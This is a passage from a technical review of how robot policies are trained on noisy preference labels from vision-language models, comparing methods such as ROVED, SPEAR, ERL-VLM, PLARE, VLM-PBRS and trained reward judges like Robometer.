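The first column puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order and ties the other two. Every direct comparison of B and C wrongly favoured C, but the column still ranks B above C because B beat both D and E.

In the second column, the labeller gets only A–D, A–E and B–E wrong. There are fewer errors than before, but all five positions tie, so the reward gives no guidance. The recovery in the first column is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' limit on what can be learned from noisy labels, because the reward model also uses the constraint that one score per position must explain every comparison.

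Errors on similar pairs may also be harmless even if they remain. A reward model that scores a pole leaning two degrees slightly higher than one leaning one degree will still train the agent to keep the pole nearly upright. Li and colleagues use this argument to explain why distance noise was often manageable in locomotion.

In manipulation, a small difference can matter more. A gripper just touching a hammer and one holding it firmly may have almost the same coordinates, but only the second can lift it. On Hammer, RIME's return was 4,058 under uniform noise but only 1,378 under 10% distance noise. PEBBLE's return fell less, from 2,478 to 2,002, so RIME's filter may again have contributed to the drop.

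### How an agent exploits the errors that remain

Even a small average error in the reward can matter once an agent starts to optimise that reward. If the model overrates a rare failure, the agent can learn to repeat it, whereas underrating a success loses a chance to reinforce good behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) describes an overrated failure in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robots, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy above a towel instead of placing it on the towel.

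*RIME* includes a proof of how reward errors accumulate. If the learned reward is wrong by $\delta$ on average over the states and actions that a policy visits, the average error in its estimated long-term value is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the value can be wrong by up to 100 times the error in a single step. The guarantee also applies only to the current policy's behaviour. When the policy changes, it may reach states where the reward model is much less accurate.

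*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that optimising a mistaken reward drove the policy away from the behaviour on which the reward had been trained, leading to high learned reward and low true reward. Noise in the preferences made the problem worse. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows a similar failure with a vision-language model that supplied the reward directly. On a nut-assembly task, the predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

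Even a reward for success may not prevent this. In the reward-shaping study, adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to a success reward helped on Window Open and the microwave task, but interfered with learning on Button Press and the burner and light-switch tasks. The burner labels were 70% accurate and the Window Open labels only 55%, so overall accuracy did not predict which reward would interfere with learning.

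Exploitation of reward errors can also go unnoticed when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They used Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that estimates the chance of success from eight frames. Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points without a clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

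The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before this training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the completion signal.

In the usual test, which pairs one success with one failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot made little progress. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to guessing. The 85% figure hid the errors that mattered because most cases were easy, and an overall label accuracy can hide them in the same way.

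Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under such a penalty produces each complete attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi^*(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its learned reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 15% of attempts succeed and score 0.8, 15% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and the remaining 70% fail in other ways and score 0.2. With $\lambda=0.5$, successes rise to 31% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%, while the other failures fall to 44%. The reward ranks success highest, yet a serious mistake also becomes more common because it replaces attempts with much lower scores.

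Before training a robot to stack cubes, the team used this rule to predict that training would increase wrong-cube stacking in only one of three arrangements of the target cube and a decoy. Wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

Robometer stayed fixed during these runs, whereas PEBBLE and its successors collect new labels as the agent changes. New labels can correct a reward that is wrong because it has never been trained on a behaviour, but they help much less if the labeller misjudges that behaviour every time. A language model that mistakes the upper drawer for the middle one will make the same mistake on new attempts, and training on more of these labels will strengthen the error in the reward model.

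## Learning well from imperfect labels

Some labels will always be wrong, so researchers have tried to limit the harm from them. Researchers can pass doubtful pairs to a better judge or avoid asking about them, change the question or the loss function, train the policy without a reward model, or limit how much the learned reward affects the policy. Each remedy suits some kinds of error better than others and needs something that ordinary preference learning does not.

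### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

A less expensive labeller can handle most pairs if a better one corrects its worst mistakes. ROVED, a system introduced in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), is based on this principle.

ROVED's fast labeller is LIV, an embedding model that, like CLIP, scores an image by how closely it matches a sentence. ROVED adds up the scores over each 50-step segment and labels the segment with the higher total as better. This takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about five seconds for a query to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores are too noisy to use alone, and agents that received them directly as a reward failed to learn the tasks.

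The program then sorts these labels with RIME's filter, which compares each label's loss under the reward model with two thresholds:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho+\beta_t s,\qquad \tau_{\text{upper}}=3\ln 10\approx 6.9$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that the program trusted at its last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training.

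Like RIME, ROVED keeps labels below the lower threshold and reverses those above the upper one. RIME leaves out the uncertain labels in between, whereas ROVED gets new answers for some of them. ROVED begins with 250 answers from the better judge. Every 3,000 steps, it labels 128 new pairs with LIV and refers up to 32 uncertain ones to the better judge, until the budget runs out.

The sorting assumes that the reward model is mostly right, so that wrong labels stand out. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.5, the lower threshold late in training is 2.85, and the program refers a pair to the better judge only if the reward model gives LIV's label less than a 6% chance of being correct. If the reward model gives the two segments even odds, the loss is 0.69 and the program keeps LIV's label. In this example, the better judge receives pairs on which the two models clearly disagree, while many close pairs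 go into training unchecked.

The better judge's answers also improve LIV. Ghosh and colleagues leave the embedding model unchanged and train small extra layers on top of it. These layers learn from the answers and from a second task that needs no labels, predicting the robot's action from the images before and after it. Without the second task, success rose at first and later fell. The team thinks this happened because the answers covered only the behaviour of an early, poor policy, and the layers did not generalise to what the robot did later.

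On most of eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the better judge. It needed 63.5% fewer answers for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for Sweep Into and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. Layers trained on one task, such as opening a door, also helped with a related one, such as opening a drawer. In the best case, reusing them reduced the number of answers from 25,000 to 2,500.

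The numbers are so large that a scripted teacher almost certainly gave the answers in the main experiments. A person would make mistakes, perhaps more often on the disputed pairs that ROVED would send them, so the saving in human effort could be smaller.

In a further test on a few tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the better judge. ROVED did at least as well as RL-VLM-F with 10,000 queries instead of 20,000, which saves about 14 hours if each query takes five seconds. Some of the original 20,000 may have been unnecessary, however. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko found little difference between 10, 20 and 40 labels per batch, though they used the labels differently.

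ROVED extends PrefVLM, which Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tested on five Meta-World tasks in *Preference VLM*. PrefVLM uses the same thresholds and extra layers as ROVED, but refers at most 5% of each batch instead of 25%. It needed 1,000 answers to match PEBBLE with 2,000, or 500 when it started from layers trained on a related task. With the same number of answers, PrefVLM also beat PEBBLE when it referred random pairs instead of uncertain ones, though by less. Part of the gain therefore comes from the vision-language model's labels and the improvements to LIV, rather than from choosing which pairs to refer.

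In the PrefVLM experiments, Ghosh and colleagues also applied the filter to LIV's labels alone, without a better judge, and success hardly improved. The reward model learned LIV's mistakes, and the filter then used that reward model to decide which labels to keep. The method needs some reliable answers to keep those mistakes from being reinforced.

### Asking only about pairs the labeller can judge

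A query costs the same whether or not the labeller states a preference. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict, from the two images, the probability that the vision-language model will state one. *SPEAR* multiplies this probability by an estimate of how much the reward model would learn from the label, and favours pairs with a high product.

The idea relies on models declining to choose more often when they are more likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this by showing five open models pairs of frames from demonstrations of four tasks. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the models declined to choose on 76% of pairs and were right on 62% of the rest. When the frames were 11 to 20 steps apart, they declined on 67% and were right on 97% of the rest. However, demonstrations are an easy test, as were the expert runs used to test Ovis2.

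On Drawer Open, the team compared this selection with RL-VLM-F's random choice of pairs, counting the queries needed to reach 30% success:

| | Queries | Declined | Usable labels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1,640 | 55.5% | 729 | 13.6 hours |
| SPEAR's selection | 960 | 29.6% | 676 | 9.1 hours |

The two runs needed almost the same number of usable labels, so most of the saving came from fewer wasted queries. Each query took about 30 seconds, so wasted ones added a lot to the total time.

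The network predicts only whether the labeller will answer, so it does not protect against a labeller that is confidently wrong. Ovis2, for example, never declined to label a pair on Button Press or Window Open, so the network would have learned that every pair was suitable.

The complete SPEAR system averaged 88.9% success on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F, but it also changes how the robot explores. The agent first follows a rough reward, based on distances between objects, that a vision-language model has written as code. Once that reward stops rising, training switches to the learned reward and mixes in stretches of random behaviour. In an ablation with a simulated labeller, these two additions raised success from 25% to 88%. PEBBLE averaged only 51% in the main experiment even though a scripted teacher supplied its labels, which also suggests that wrong labels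 were not the main obstacle.

Wu and colleagues also trained a physical Mobile ALOHA robot from scratch to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. Training took 500 to 720 comparisons per task, labelled by Qwen3-VL-8B. They report when training converged but not success rates. A person had to put the object back after every 50 steps, or about 360 times for the drawer.

### Rating one segment at a time

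A labeller that rates each segment separately can record that two segments are equally bad. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in ERL-VLM. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes a single segment, then rates it, for example as bad, average or good. Each query contains half as much material as a comparison, and the program does not have to discard any "unsure" answers.

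To train on ratings, the program rescales each segment's predicted total to a value $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1. It divides this range into classes with boundaries $\bar R_0\le\bar R_1\le\dots\le\bar R_n$, and the probability of rating $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{-(\tilde R-\bar R_i)(\tilde R-\bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-(\tilde R-\bar R_j)(\tilde R-\bar R_{j+1})}}$$

The exponent is positive only when $\tilde R$ lies between the two boundaries, so the class whose range includes the score is the most likely. The program sets the boundaries so that each class contains about as many segments as the labeller assigned to it.

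This causes trouble early in training, when nearly every segment is bad. All the segments in a batch may have the same rating, which gives no basis for setting boundaries between ratings, and the reward model learns to predict "bad" for everything. Something similar probably happened with the 0-to-1 scores in the RL-VLM-F experiments. ERL-VLM therefore draws every batch from all the ratings and gives more weight to the rare ones.

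Luu and colleagues compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F at equal numbers of queries on three Meta-World tasks and 20 household tasks in ALFRED, a simulator where the agent chooses actions such as "open" and "pick up". With the household tasks grouped into four types, there were seven results, and ERL-VLM beat all the baselines on six. The gap was largest in ALFRED, where RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing from about 75 comparisons per task. Each result averages only three runs, and the ALFRED agents started with three human demonstrations of each task.

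The team trained policies for a real Sawyer arm from 50 recorded demonstrations per task. The arm opened a drawer in 60% of trials with ERL-VLM's reward, 37% with a reward given only at the end of each demonstration, and 23% with imitation alone.

When most attempts fail, ratings are less useful because the reward model is trained to treat two segments rated "bad" as equally bad, even if one came much closer to the goal. Finer grades would help in principle, but a four-level scale worked less well than a two- or three-level one on both tasks tested, probably because the labeller became less consistent.

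### Why absolute error resists flipped labels

ERL-VLM also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error. If the reward model gives probability $p$ to the recorded label, cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others. The total is $2(1-p)$, which never exceeds 2.

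In the earlier example with a 73% prediction, cross-entropy gave the surprising label 2.7 times the strength of the expected one, while absolute error gives both labels equal strength. If the model gives a label only a 1% chance, that label has about one-fiftieth of the strength under absolute error that it would have under cross-entropy.

This also makes random flips cancel out. With two possible answers, the losses for the right and wrong labels always add up to 2. If $L$ is the loss on the right label and a share $e$ of labels are flipped, the average loss is

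$$(1-e)L+e(2-L)=(1-2e)L+2e$$

The second term is constant, so as long as $e$ is below one half, the prediction that minimises the loss on correct labels also minimises the loss on noisy ones. Cross-entropy does not have this property, which is why random flips compress the learned rewards. With three ratings, absolute error can tolerate up to two-thirds of the labels being wrong if the errors are split evenly between the two wrong ratings.

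In ERL-VLM's ablations, this change of loss gave the largest improvement. On Drawer Open, Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which keeps cross-entropy but assumes that a fixed 10% of labels are random. It did not help, and they suggest that the true error rate is too hard to estimate.

Müller and Kudenko found no such benefit for pairwise labels. Both losses gave similar results on four Meta-World tasks. They suspect that Ovis2's order bias was the cause. This bias shrinks the difference between two images' scores without changing which image scores higher, which is all their method needs.

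Changing the loss can help only a little when labels are this poor, because the factor $1-2e$ in the formula weakens the signal under absolute error too. Ovis2's labels for Door Open and Drawer Open were no better than chance, so they contained no signal to recover. If a labeller is usually wrong about some kind of pair, $1-2e$ is negative for those pairs and absolute error favours the wrong answer.

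### Training the policy directly on the labels

A reward model can add errors of its own, which the learning algorithm then builds into its estimates of long-term value. PLARE, which Luu and colleagues tested on recordings, does not use a reward model. It uses contrastive preference learning, an existing technique that trains the policy to make the recorded actions in the preferred segment more probable than those in the other.

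In place of a segment's total reward, the method uses a discounted sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions:

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the labeller preferred $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)}+e^{\lambda S(\sigma^2)}}$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with $S$ as the score. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the discounted log-probabilities add up to −20 for the first segment and −30 for the second, the scores are −2 and −3, and the first segment is preferred with a probability of 73%. When log-probabilities are negative and $\lambda$ is below 1, the loss is smaller if the actions in both segments are likely than if they are unlikely, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

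To limit the effect of wrong labels, PLARE discards ties and uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it is harder for the network to memorise exceptions. The results below come from 2,500 recordings per task, about half of them successful. The second column excludes ties, and the other columns give success rates.

| Task | Correct labels | Imitating all recordings | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Same technique, true labels |
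|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70.0% | 61.5% | 67.4% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep Into | 69.4% | 49.3% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Plate Slide | 80.7% | 39.1% | 49.0% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Door Open | 70.0% | 57.5% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

About 30% of the labels were wrong in both the drawer and door tasks. These errors lowered performance by about two percentage points on the drawer and 14 on the door, so the error rate again does not predict how much performance falls. The team chose the dropout rate for each task by looking at the results, but this made little difference. With a rate of 0.25 for every task, PLARE would have averaged 68.7% instead of 70.0%.

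PLARE also did best in the real-robot tests described earlier, although ten trials per task are modest evidence. In simulation, training took 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for RL-VLM-F, but collecting the labels took far longer for both.

The policy learns which recorded actions to favour and does not explore to find better ones, so the recordings must contain useful actions. Gemini also judges frames rather than the actions the policy learns. It compares three frames from each segment and may prefer a segment simply because its drawer was already half open at the start. The loss then makes that segment's actions more probable, even if they did nothing to open the drawer.

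### Using the learned score only as guidance

If a robot's success can be detected reliably, the learned score does not have to define the task. VLM-PBRS, Müller and Kudenko's method, adds guidance from the labels to a correct reward for success, using a technique called potential-based reward shaping. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is an estimate of how promising state $s$ is. On each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the success reward plus

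$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A move to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and a move to a less promising one incurs a penalty. Over an episode from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)]+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The program sets the potential of the final state to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the episode starts, so the agent cannot change it. A policy that earns five points more than another from the same start without shaping still earns five more with it, so the best policy remains the best however wrong the potential is.

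The same cancellation stops the agent from collecting bonuses in a loop. If the potential is 0.2 with the drawer closed and 0.5 with it half open, then without discounting, opening the drawer adds 0.3 to the reward and closing it subtracts 0.3. With discounting, the loop makes a small loss. If the learned score were used directly as the reward, the agent could hold the drawer half open and receive 0.5 at every step.

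VLM-PBRS trains a preference model on labelled images, as RL-VLM-F does, and sets the potential to 0.9 times a sigmoid of the model's score. This keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so reaching the goal always yields a positive net reward. The guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training.

The cancellation is also why the method needs a separate success reward. On its own, the shaping term adds up to the same total for every policy from a given start, so it doesn't favour any of them. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) had already rewarded agents for increases in a score learned from a language model's rankings, in grid worlds and simulated bodies. Müller and Kudenko note that this reward departs from the shaping formula, so agents trained on it can still learn a suboptimal policy.

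The VLM-PBRS experiments used labels from small open models. With the success reward alone, many runs never reached the goal by chance and learned nothing. With VLM-PBRS, all five runs on both Button Press and Window Open moved quickly towards the best policy within the first 200,000 of a million steps. Performance on the three kitchen tasks also improved, but more slowly and less reliably. On Door Open and Drawer Open, where the labels were about as good as guesses, VLM-PBRS did slightly better than the success reward alone but much worse than the hand-designed reward.

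The random-flip test on Door Open isolates the effect of label errors. It used a scripted teacher with accuracies from 0 to 1 and ran each level 20 times. The labels sped up learning at accuracies of about 0.6 and above, but below 0.5 they tended to make early learning slower than it was without shaping.

The agents still learned the task when every label was wrong, which the sizes of the two rewards help to explain. The success reward is 1 for every step that the door stays open, which adds up to almost 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The potential can never make a difference of more than 0.9, so once an agent opens the door by chance, the success reward easily outweighs the misleading guidance. Even these runs eventually did better than those without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential, even a wrong one, may make the agent explore more efficiently.

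The test flipped labels at random on one task. The guarantee also covers errors that depend on the pair being compared, but it applies only to which policy is best, not to how long the agent takes to find it. On a task where the agent is much less likely to succeed by chance, a misleading potential could keep it from reaching the goal within a realistic training time.

### What the remedies cost and take for granted

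| Method | Labels | What it needs | Errors that remain a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROVED | 30,000 per run, mostly from a fast embedding model | A more reliable judge for some pairs | Mistakes that the reward model has already learned |
| SPEAR | 40 queries per 10,000 steps, about 30 seconds each | Measured distances between objects, for its early reward | Confident mistakes |
| ERL-VLM | Up to 10,000 ratings per Meta-World task | Examples of every rating | Differences between segments with the same rating |
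| PLARE | 10,000 comparisons, about ten hours | Recordings with many successes | A preference for segments with poor actions |
| VLM-PBRS | About 5,000 comparisons, from a model that runs on one graphics card | A correct signal of success | Errors that slow exploration |

Simply asking the model fewer questions takes less compute but is riskier. In the smaller Drawer Open experiment by Katkuri and colleagues, described earlier, ranking random frames took 182 model calls, compared with 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. Average success over all five runs was 49%, compared with 92% for RL-VLM-F, although the difference was not statistically significant.

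Readers cannot rank the remedies by their published improvements. Most of the papers compare their method with RL-VLM-F, but its success rate on Drawer Open was 34% in Wu and colleagues' rerun and 100% in Ni and colleagues'. A larger gain may therefore come from a weaker baseline result rather than a better method.

The choice therefore depends mainly on what information is available. If a sensor can detect when the drawer is open, VLM-PBRS is the safest option, because wrong labels cannot change which policy is best. No simple sensor can measure success for a goal such as walking naturally. A vision-language model could classify the outcomes instead, but any failure it misclassified as a success would earn the full reward, and the guarantee would apply to the wrong goal. In such cases, even a few hundred reliable answers are valuable, because they can correct mistakes that a filter would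 miss.

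## Models trained specifically to judge robot behaviour

Researchers can train a model on robot recordings so that it judges them better, instead of correcting a general model's labels afterwards. Training takes thousands of labelled comparisons, which people are too slow to provide, so most of the work goes into finding comparisons whose answer is already known.

### Labels from a simulator

An early example is CriticGPT, which is unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name. In *Enhancing Robotic Manipulation with AI Feedback from Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, to compare two videos of a Meta-World task. The videos came from agents at different stages of training, so the attempts varied in quality. For each pair, a script used the rewards, the distances to the goal and whether the task was complete to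 name the better attempt and fill in a template for a short written analysis. The team made 1,500 examples for each of 16 tasks. CriticGPT learned to produce both the analysis and the verdict from the videos alone.

On five tasks outside the training set, CriticGPT agreed with the script on 99.9% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 agreed on only 41%, worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to answer in the required form. CriticGPT's accuracy was 70.6% when the two behaviours in a pair were similar in quality. A version saved halfway through training scored 99.0% on the ordinary pairs but 49.9%, about chance, on the close ones.

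The team then trained reward models on CriticGPT's labels. On most tasks, including some that CriticGPT had not trained on, agents learned faster with these rewards than with a reward for success alone. Late in training, however, the agents stopped improving. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model no longer ranking behaviour correctly.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, labelled their training pairs without using the simulator's reward. For each Meta-World task, they recorded a hand-written controller completing the task, the same controller stopping after half of the stages, and a robot moving at random. A "half" attempt at opening a drawer might grip the handle but not pull it. The way each video was made determines its rank. VLP learns from three kinds of comparison:

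- **Same task.** Both videos match the instruction, and the more complete attempt wins.
- **Wrong instruction.** Both videos show one task and the instruction describes another, so the label is a tie.
- **Different tasks.** Only one video shows the task in the instruction, and that video wins.

The last rule produces some odd labels. If the instruction is to open a drawer, a robot moving aimlessly next to a drawer ranks above one that skilfully presses a button. Meta-World tasks mostly involve different objects, so VLP could learn this rule by recognising the object without judging the behaviour.

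VLP is a small network on top of CLIP, and its training took six hours on one consumer graphics card. It scores each video on how well the video follows the instruction and prefers the one with the higher score. After training on 45 tasks, it agreed with the scripted teacher on 97.4% of pairs from five other tasks.

Those test pairs were fairly easy. The team had sorted each task's recordings into two clusters and built the pairs from segments of both, which tends to pair unlike behaviours. On the same test, rewards from R3M, an image encoder trained on videos of people, were correct 85% of the time without any preference training.

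VLP's accuracy was 97.0% whether the instruction gave the object's colour correctly or incorrectly. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to errors in the instruction. It also suggests that VLP does not use colour, which would be a serious fault if the robot had to choose between a red button and a green one.

### Labels from the order of frames

A program can compare frames from a recording of a successful attempt without a judge. In a video of a drawer being opened, for example, the drawer is usually further open at the end than in the middle, so the program can label the later of two frames as better. Eleven frames from one video give 55 pairs. The program can also give each frame a progress score, $p_t=t/T$, where $t$ is the time of the frame and $T$ is the length of the recording.

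Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, applied this to recordings from 24 sources, mostly real robots. They trained three separate judges from Qwen3-VL-8B. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, one rates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and one classifies the task as complete or incomplete.

On held-out recordings, training helped only a little. The comparison judge's rank correlation with the true time order rose from 0.257 to 0.296. If it always picked a winner, it ordered about 65% of pairs correctly, up from 63%. Accuracy at detecting completion rose from 69.2% to 69.4%. The progress judge's average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible scores, a program that always answered 0.5 would have a lower average error, 0.273.

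Some of this error may come from the labels, because time is an imperfect measure of progress:

- A person controlling the robot may miss the handle, back away and try again. The frames of the retreat come later, so they count as better than the first approach.
- Progress is rarely steady. If reaching the handle takes half of the recording, the label is 50% before the drawer has moved.
- Some tasks require a step back, such as moving an object out of the way and returning it later.
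- Recordings often continue after the task is done. In one collection used to train Robometer, a judge described below, the task was typically complete after 70% of the recording.

A more basic problem is that successful recordings contain few failures. A model trained on them learns what the later stages of a good attempt look like, but gets little evidence about how to score an attempt in which the robot drops an object or opens the wrong drawer.

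The progress judge was more useful in practice than its error on the time labels would suggest. It agreed with the simulator on 80% of pairs of attempts from a partly trained policy in ManiSkill3. Wu and colleagues then used each judge as a reward to improve that policy. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress judge, compared with 54.4% with the untrained Qwen3-VL given the same prompts and 60.7% with the simulator's reward. They trained only one policy per reward, so chance could explain differences of this size.

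The results on physical robots were clearer. The team recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks and scored them with the progress judge. They then trained the policy to imitate the attempts, giving more weight to high-scoring ones and discarding low-scoring ones. Each success rate below comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Attempts scored by untrained Qwen3-VL | Attempts scored by the trained judge |
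|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The untrained model's scores made the policy worse on two tasks, while the trained judge's scores improved it on all four.

### Adding failed attempts

Robometer is the reward model that often failed to penalise opening the wrong drawer in the experiment described earlier. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as people. It learns progress from the order of frames in successful recordings, and also learns from comparisons between whole attempts. These come from three sources:

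- **Success and failure.** A successful attempt beats a failed one with the same instruction. Where people have scored partial success, the higher score wins.
- **Different tasks.** The attempt that matches the instruction beats one at another task.
- **Rewound video.** A clip that plays forwards beats a copy that runs backwards for part or all of its length, so that, for example, an opened drawer closes again.

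Robometer takes eight frames from each of two videos and predicts which attempt is better. Using the same number of frames for both prevents it from judging quality by video length. It also estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame of the first video.

To test the model, the team recorded new attempts at three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. They measured how well the model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order, and a $\tau$ of 0.64 means that 82% are.

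A version trained only on progress labels had a $\tau$ of about 0.3, even though its progress estimates rose reliably along successful videos. Adding comparisons that needed no failed recordings raised $\tau$ to about 0.5, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. This is good evidence that a model can learn from frame order to track progress in successful videos, but not to recognise failure. Removing rewound video lowered $\tau$ to 0.48.

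Showing the model both videos together also helped. When Liang and colleagues instead scored each video separately and applied the Bradley-Terry loss, $\tau$ was only 0.33. They suggest that this prevents the model from directly comparing details in the two videos.

They also corrected for recordings that ran too long. For each source, they watched ten recordings, marked when the task was finished, and treated all frames after a typical finishing point as complete. This took about two minutes per source. Where finishing times varied too much, they dropped the progress labels and used the recordings only for comparisons.

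On a real Franka arm, Robometer supplied the reward and judged when each attempt had succeeded. In about 40 minutes of practice, the success rate for moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table rose from 20% to 85%. With a judge from *RoboReward*, the success rate reached 55%, because that judge often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Robometer's different-task comparisons are meant to prevent this mistake, but the wrong-drawer experiment shows that they do not always succeed.

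### Stretching a few demonstrations or labels

With some material from the task itself, a program can produce labels without a general-purpose judge. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, use a few expert demonstrations. Their method, PGPG, measures how fully an attempt has passed through the stages of a demonstration in the right order. Let $m(t,j)$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between frame $t$ of the attempt and frame $j$ of the demonstration. By time $t$, the attempt's coverage of the demonstration up to frame $j$ is

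$$K(t,j)=\max\big[\,m(t,j)\,K(t,j-1),\ K(t-1,j)\,\big]$$

The progress score at time $t$ is the coverage of all the demonstration frames except the last, multiplied by the similarity to the last frame. Suppose a demonstration has two frames, one of the gripper on the handle and one of the open drawer. An attempt that matches them in order with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. If the gripper never comes near the handle and the first similarity is only 0.1, the score is 0.08. Unlike labels based on time, this score allows the attempt to be faster or slower than the demonstration.

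PGPG compares segments by how much the score rises within each. If one segment goes from 0.70 to 0.75 and another from 0.10 to 0.40, PGPG ranks the second higher because its score rose by 0.30 rather than 0.05. Adding up the scores at every step would favour the first, because it started closer to the goal. PGPG calculates the rise against several demonstrations and keeps the largest, so it does not penalise an attempt for using a different valid strategy.

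Luu and colleagues tested PGPG on five simulated manipulation tasks, starting from policies that succeeded about 40% of the time. After training on PGPG's labels, the policies averaged 75% success. Policies trained on labels from summed scores, instead of rises in score, averaged 47%. The researchers tested the effect of the number of demonstrations on two tasks, where results stopped improving after 10 to 20. But the starting policies had already learned from 80 to 120 demonstrations per task, so the whole process needs more than 20.

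PGPG discards pairs whose rises are too similar. A strict threshold made the remaining labels almost perfectly accurate but left so few that the policy got much worse. A moderate threshold worked best. The method also assumes that attempts move steadily towards the goal, so it has trouble with tasks that require backtracking.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten labelled pairs instead of demonstrations. Its method, VOTP, uses a general video model to convert every segment into a vector, then uses optimal transport to match unlabelled segments to labelled ones. Optimal transport pairs up two whole collections so as to minimise a total penalty, which grows with the distance between paired vectors. A segment can be split between several matches.

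Suppose there is one labelled pair, in which $\sigma^1$ beat $\sigma^2$, and two new segments, A and B. A matches $\sigma^1$ with weight 0.4 and $\sigma^2$ with weight 0.1, while B has the opposite weights. The evidence that A is better is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.4-0.1\times0.1}{0.25}=0.6$$

on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.25 is the largest value that the top line could have. If A and B matched the labelled segments equally well, the result would be zero. VOTP adds up this evidence over all the labelled pairs and drops new pairs with weak evidence. In this way, ten labels become thousands.

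In the experiments, a scripted teacher supplied the ten labels. The unlabelled pairs came from existing recordings, with about 10,000 pairs for locomotion tasks and 50,000 for Meta-World. PGPG needs examples of success, whereas VOTP can start from comparisons between poor attempts. But with only ten labelled pairs, one mistaken human answer would carry over to every new segment that resembled those in the mislabelled pair.

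### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

Trained judges appear much more accurate than prompted models, which often score roughly 50% to 75% on robot-arm tasks, but the tests differ in ways that affect accuracy.

| System | Agreement | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | 99.9% | Agents at different stages of training |
| CriticGPT | 70.6% | Attempts of similar quality |
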